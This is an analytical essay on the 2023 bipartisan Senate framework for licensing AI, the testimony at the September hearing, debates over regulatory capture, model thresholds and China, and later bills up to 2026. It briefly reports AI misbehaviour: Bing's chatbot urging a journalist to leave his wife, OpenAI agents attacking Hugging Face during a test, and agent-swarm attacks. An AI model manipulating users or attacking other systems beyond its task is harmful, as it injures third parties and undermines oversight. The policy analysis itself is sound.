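The fourth part, on transparency, is in some respects more detailed than the licensing part. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the whole passage. Developers would give users and the businesses deploying a model essential information about its training data, accuracy, limitations and safety. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate models. People would have a right to know when they were interacting with AI, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database that included serious incidents.

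The last part protects consumers and children. Companies using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected, who could ask for a human to review the decision. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face "strict limits."

### Two companies under the framework

A company that built a general-purpose model about as capable as GPT-4 would clearly have to register, even though Altman had told Hirono that licences were not meant for what such models could do. The company would set up the four programmes, submit to an audit and give its customers the required information about the model. If the model later helped a fraudster or invented a dangerous medical treatment, the company might have to report the incident, which would then appear in the public database.

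The framework does not specify whether a company needs a new licence when it releases an improved version of a licensed model. The senators wrote of companies registering and seeking licences, which suggests that a company could get one licence and keep updating its model. On that reading, it could make the model much more dangerous without applying again. If each model needed its own licence, the oversight body would have to decide how much a model must change to count as a new one, and companies change their models often.

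A vendor of facial recognition software might sell to both a police department and a phone manufacturer. Its model may be small and cheap compared with GPT-4, but the framework covers the vendor because of how customers use the model. However, the senators listed facial recognition itself as a high-risk situation, without distinguishing between identifying a suspect in a crowd and unlocking a phone. A bill would have to specify whether the phone software also needed a licence.

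Under the framework, a man wrongly arrested after a false match could sue the vendor over a violation of his civil rights, and the vendor would have to report the error. The police would arguably have had to tell him that they had used AI and let him ask for a human review, though the framework applies that duty to "companies", and a police department is not one. The department would not need a licence, even if its officers had ignored the vendor's warnings about poor photographs.

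The framework has other gaps that affect both companies. It has no threshold for calling a general-purpose model "sophisticated", no penalties for a company that releases a model without a licence, and no exemptions for universities, small firms, free open-source models or the armed forces. In its reading of the framework's five parts, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, was sympathetic to licensing but noted that Congress would first have to define its key elements.

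The senators also left the form of the oversight body open. The independent federal office they had described to Kang could be a commission with members from both parties, an agency under one director, or an office inside an existing department. They did not make clear whether it would be independent of the president, the industry or both.

The framework doesn't make clear whether companies need a licence or only have to register. Registering means telling the government what they are doing, while getting a licence means asking for permission to do it. The heading of the first part calls for a licensing regime, but the sentence about which companies it covers only requires them to register. GeekWire treated the two as one registration and licensing process, which is the natural reading. A company lawyer could still argue that every company on the list must register, but that Congress had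 yet to decide which ones need a licence.

### The hearing of 12 September

Blumenthal invited criticism at the third hearing and said he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. The witnesses were Dally, Microsoft president Brad Smith, and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog.

Smith supported the framework most warmly. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he praised it for letting Congress "listen and learn before addressing every detail". He told the senators that licensing was essential for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses, but could not deal with everything. He said the FDA, for example, should keep approving drugs and would need to learn how to assess AI itself.

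Microsoft conceded little by this, since it had already proposed a new agency and licences for powerful models and data centres in May, as Fortune (2023) reported. By May 2025, however, Smith and Altman were both urging senators to take a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*.

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, questioned the framework most closely, asking whether a law would require a company to have a licence to train a model, to sell it or to use it. Smith thought it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He compared a future model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before United Airlines can fly it. He added that a company might also have to tell the oversight body when it began and finished training a model. The framework's registration requirement would then apply when training began, and its licensing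 requirement before release.

Ossoff also asked which models should need a licence. Smith said that a model like GPT-4, which did perhaps 10,000 things well, was relatively easy to regulate because few companies could afford to make one. But an academic might build a cheap open-source model that did only four things well and could help someone create the next pandemic virus. A rule based on size or cost would not cover such a model. Smith had no answer to this problem, and he warned against licences that only big companies could obtain and against requiring licences for people who did not need them.

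Smith did propose additions. For AI that controlled something like the power grid, he wanted developers to build in a safety brake that could shut the system down, and operators to test the brake regularly. The system would also have to run in a licensed data centre, which would provide a second way to stop it. Smith wrote that the framework already recognised the need for safety brakes, but the senators had used the phrase to mean notices and human review. Those measures help someone whose loan application a computer has rejected, but they would not stop a power failure.

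Smith also wanted rules like those that make banks verify their customers' identities. Cloud providers would have to know who was using powerful models, and developers would have to run those models on licensed infrastructure. There is a good security reason for both requirements, though Microsoft sells cloud computing and would have gained from the second. Smith also asked the senators to do more to promote AI in public services.

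Dally accepted stricter licensing for high-risk sectors but wanted to regulate applications. He said a model that chooses a medical procedure can kill a patient, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste power and make people uncomfortable. He described uncontrollable general AI as science fiction and said people could stay in control by keeping a human between a model's output and anything dangerous. That is sensible advice, but it works only if companies follow it, and some will want to avoid paying someone to do that job.

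Dally was most doubtful about controlling the spread of AI. The framework relied on export controls, but he said that no country or company held a "chokepoint". Foreign buyers who could not get American chips would buy others, he argued, and programmers would then write their software for those chips instead. Nvidia, his employer, had an obvious interest in selling its chips abroad. His point about models was harder to dismiss. Developers could train them in a data centre anywhere in the world, so strict rules on creating them might only move the work abroad. Smith replied that companies and countries should sometimes refuse a sale even if someone else would make it.

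Hartzog applauded the senators for using several tools at once but warned against "half measures", which he defined as necessary but insufficient steps that leave a harmful business model intact. He gave audits, assessments and certifications as examples because companies can turn them into box-ticking. The four programmes the framework requires for a licence could also become box-ticking.

Hartzog wanted lawmakers to regulate the design of AI systems and impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on the companies behind them. He also wanted to outlaw some uses, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places. The senators would license a facial recognition vendor that had the right procedures, but Hartzog would forbid it to sell systems for watching crowds, however good its procedures were.

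Hawley put all his questions to Smith and hardly touched on how licensing would work. He believed children could use Microsoft's Bing chatbot from the age of 13, and he began by asking Smith to raise the limit and verify ages properly. Smith would not commit to this. He described a South Korean plan to give pupils an AI mathematics tutor and did not want to deny an eighth grader that kind of help. Hawley reminded him that the chatbot had urged a journalist to leave his wife. Smith said the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, a use Microsoft had not envisioned, and that the company had fixed the problem the next day.

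"I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig," Hawley said. When he asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith said that he was not asking for trust and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet. Hawley had the stronger argument, since Microsoft could have raised the age limit without waiting for Congress. But Smith's account also shows that testing before release finds only the problems that testers think to look for.

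Smith had predicted that AI would take orders at fast-food drive-throughs, work he said involved no creativity. Hawley objected that this was often a young person's first job, and that blue-collar wages had been flat for decades. Smith said he had been predicting the change, not praising it, and hoped AI would raise the incomes of people without degrees. Neither proposed adding anything to the framework's plan to monitor employment.

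Hawley questioned Smith most sharply about China. He asked about Microsoft's research centre in Beijing and a database of 10 million faces that the company had released in 2016, which he said China had used to train facial recognition software. Smith did not know about the database and promised to find out. He said China brought in only 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, and Hawley replied that the company could then afford to leave. The third part of the framework still needed much work, because export controls on models and chips would not necessarily cover photographs that anyone could download, or what engineers learn in a Beijing laboratory.

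Kennedy told the witnesses that the Senate was not nearly ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose". He expected small steps and recommended starting with his bill with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. It would require companies to tell consumers when AI had generated something and who owned the AI.

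## Would a licensing agency work? Capture, scope and competition with China

In May 2023, less than four months before he endorsed a licensing framework, Hawley warned the subcommittee that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he thought the past hundred years proved it. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had just used the same history to argue for an agency, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He said Congress had created commissions when railways were running over farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. The railway example supports Hawley's argument more than Welch's, because the Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887, shielded railways and trucking firms from competition for much of its existence. Congress abolished it in 1995.

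### Capture

Capture could happen even under an honest agency if, as Marcus warned, the cost of compliance drove out small firms. Altman raised the same danger with Welch and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He also saw an advantage in having so few of them, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. Marcus was more worried about a handful of companies shaping what people believe, which he called a mixture of technocracy and oligarchy. An agency supervising only five companies could inspect each one closely, but it would depend on them for most of what it knew.

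Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in enforcement, warned that a new agency might lack the competence to regulate AI companies. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and "you guys will run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every regulatory success. His examples included the Food and Drug Administration, Marcus's model for licensing, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, Altman's model for global rules.

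Hawley nevertheless signed the framework. He had changed his position by 7 June, when he included licences in his five principles, but he seems never to have explained the change in public. The most likely reason is that both the principles and the framework paired licences with a right to sue, so an injured person would not have to rely on the agency. He still worried about the companies' influence. In September he complained to Kang that technology executives had too much weight in the private meetings on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was holding.

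The framework's conflict-of-interest rules only partly address Marcus's concerns. They could deter officials from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there, but they would not reduce the compliance costs that worried him. They could also make it harder for the agency to hire experts, which was Blumenthal's concern, since many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for the companies that build them. The framework's public incident database and its access for independent researchers are probably better protection, because outsiders could see what the agency had missed.

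OpenAI's conduct before and after the hearing is the best evidence of what the companies wanted. A month after Altman testified, *Time* magazine published documents showing that in 2022 OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for a voluntary federal arrangement that would override state AI laws. That May, Altman reversed the advice he had given Blumenthal's subcommittee two years earlier, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before powerful AI is released would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political committee with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI rules.

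This record counts against the simplest theory of capture, that OpenAI wanted licences to keep out competitors. A company with that plan would have kept asking for them. The record better fits a pattern Blumenthal described at the end of the May hearing, in which many industries support rules in general, "but not those rules", and then object to each one, though he thought the AI companies were different. By the autumn of 2026, Roll Call reported, OpenAI was again telling reporters that it wanted a federal law that "materially raises the safety bar", without committing to licences.

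Suspicion of the companies' motives now comes from left and right. In September 2026, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that finances, not safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown. They thought the government could use existing laws. President Trump asked that month when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. These arguments don't show whether the models are dangerous, which has to be tested, but they do support keeping the companies from writing the tests.

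### Which models, or which uses?

IBM's Montgomery wanted little or no licensing of AI models. She proposed regulating how AI systems are used, which IBM calls "precision regulation". Congress would define the riskiest uses and put the strictest rules on them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI and, for high-risk uses, test for bias and other effects on the public. When Graham pressed her on whether AI tools should need a licence, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes", but she did not think a new agency was necessary.

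One advantage of this approach is that much of the law already exists. Montgomery pointed out that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible whether a person or a machine made the decision. The approach also doesn't require anyone to determine how powerful the machine was. Its main weakness is enforcement. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed.

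Hirono objected that one model has countless uses. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she did not see how a rule based on use would tell them apart. Booker added that nobody could yet list all the high-risk uses. Election fraud is illegal whoever commits it and with whatever tool, as Montgomery could have replied, but the law helps only if the authorities can find the culprit. A foreign government running a disinformation campaign will not complete an impact assessment either, so the developer may be the only party able to prevent the harm.

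Later events have supported Hirono's position. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them for anything a regulator might have classified. The European Union also moved towards her position. Montgomery had praised the EU's draft AI Act as very close to IBM's approach. The final law of 2024 still ranks uses by risk, but it adds separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

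Regulating models themselves requires deciding which models to cover. Ossoff asked Altman to define what a law should cover, and Altman suggested two kinds of threshold. The easier one would require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He said the amount would have to change, and might have to fall as companies found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Less capable models, including those from start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, would face lighter rules.

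Asked for examples of capabilities, Altman named helping to create new biological agents and persuading or manipulating people. The second would have covered far more than he intended. If the experiment Marcus cited was right that language models shift users' opinions, GPT-4, which Altman did not want to license, might already have met that threshold. A company also can't be sure whether a model meets a capability threshold until it has trained and tested it, whereas it can estimate the computing power in advance.

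Governments mostly used computing power to decide which AI models their rules would cover. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European law presumes that a model poses "systemic" risk if its training used more than 10²⁵.

The Chinese company DeepSeek soon showed that a capable model could fall below such a threshold. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model built on V3 that rivalled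 OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many mathematics and programming tests. A fixed threshold would miss a model like that, but lowering it over time would gradually bring in the small developers whom Altman wanted to leave alone.

The legal scholar and computer scientist Neel Guha and colleagues made a broader criticism in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argued that proposals often do not match the harm that prompted them, and that changing another area of law may work better. They also argued that the aims of regulation conflict, so no regime can deliver safety, accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias all at once. They added that experts had not agreed on how to measure most of these qualities, and that any scheme's scope was likely to expand.

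Much of this criticism applies to the senators' framework. Licensing general-purpose models is a roundabout way to deal with sexual deepfakes, which Congress can outlaw directly. An auditor checking for bias may need personal data that the privacy rules bar the company from keeping. The criticism is less damaging to a licence that covers only a few catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Such a licence would have fewer aims to reconcile, though it would still need a test that experts trusted.

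### Competition with China

When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress". The argument is strongest when the danger comes from whoever builds the most powerful system. If a rival government is going to build it, American caution does not reduce the danger and may deprive the United States of its influence over how the technology develops. Durbin noted that an American agency could govern American companies but would have no authority over what arrived from abroad.

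In 2023, before he turned against government approval, Altman thought the two aims were compatible. He wanted the United States to go first and then use its position in the supply of advanced chips to get other countries to adopt common standards.

How much a licence would slow a company depends on what it covers and how long it takes to get. Marcus agreed that research had to keep pace with foreign rivals, but he distinguished it from release to 100 million people. A licence needed only for release would not restrict research, though it would delay the income that pays for it. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so a review of that length, run alongside the company's own testing, need not have delayed the release much. But reviews often take longer than planned, and companies now release models far more frequently.

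China's own rules also weaken the argument. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public there have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion, so in effect many chatbots need the state's permission. DeepSeek became one of the world's leading AI developers under that system. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese reviews are largely about political content, but DeepSeek's success shows that a country can require approval for public release and still compete.

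By September 2026 the Republican leadership had adopted the broadest form of the China argument. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trump went further in a social media post, calling the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity "a HOAX". He wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and promised that nobody would stop AI during his own term.

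On 29 September Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments listing controls and audits that companies should carry out. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The next day, at a hearing on AI agents that Hawley chaired, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, replied that voluntary commitments were not enough. Blumenthal had made the same objection to the White House commitments of July 2023.

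### What became of the framework

Blumenthal had hoped to have a full bill ready by the end of 2023, but it never appeared. Parts of the framework were included in other bills, though licensing was not. One part became law in May 2025, when Trump signed the Take It Down Act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

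Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their closest substitute for a licensing agency, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy.

| | Framework (2023) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk situations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
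| Testing | The company tests; the oversight body can audit | The Energy Department tests, partly in secret, with help from outside experts |
| Condition for release | A licence | Taking part in the programme and handing over code, training data and other material on request |
| Penalty | None specified | At least $1 million for each day of violation |
| Duration | No end date | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

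The bill is much more precise than the framework, and its fine makes it enforceable. But a company that took part could release its model however badly the tests went, because the Energy Department could only report its findings, not refuse permission as a licensing body could. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, so the senators had put off the question of licensing until there was evidence to settle it. That was sensible, given how little anyone knew about testing in 2023.

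Choosing the Energy Department partly addresses Blumenthal's worry about expertise, because the department runs the national laboratories and already handles nuclear secrets. It does less to address Hawley's worry about capture. The president can fire the energy secretary at will, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax could appoint someone who barely tests anything.

The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" is also very broad. Roll Call noted that it includes serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, as well as loss of control and use as a weapon by foreign adversaries. This brings back several items from Hawley's May 2023 list. Including labour markets also illustrates Guha and colleagues' point about mismatch, because no laboratory test of a model can show how it will affect wages.

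In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They cited the recent attacks by swarms of AI agents and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The attacks support outside testing, but the bill's ban alone would not have stopped the one on Hugging Face. The ban covers giving the model to people outside the company, and the agents were still inside OpenAI when they started the attack. Government testers might have found the danger earlier if they had seen the model before then.

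A rival draft, which Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating with Cruz and Klobuchar, came closer to licensing. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Reuters reporting, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike a licensing system, the draft would apparently let a company release a model without prior approval unless the government blocked it. It would still have let the government keep a dangerous model off the market, which S. 2938 would not allow if the company cooperated.

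In exchange, the draft would override state AI laws, and the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

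Smaller proposals did little better. Kennedy, who had recommended small steps in 2023, wanted a law requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. He said a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). A Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). The top Democrat on the Commerce Committee then published her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

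Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the election and will take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). S. 2938 will lapse on that date unless Congress passes it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

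Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked both candidates for a plan in a letter of 19 November. He wanted outside evaluation, a special Senate committee on AI and possibly a ban on AI that improves itself without human control, but he did not mention licences (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, so Republicans like Hawley will still matter. Any bill will also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
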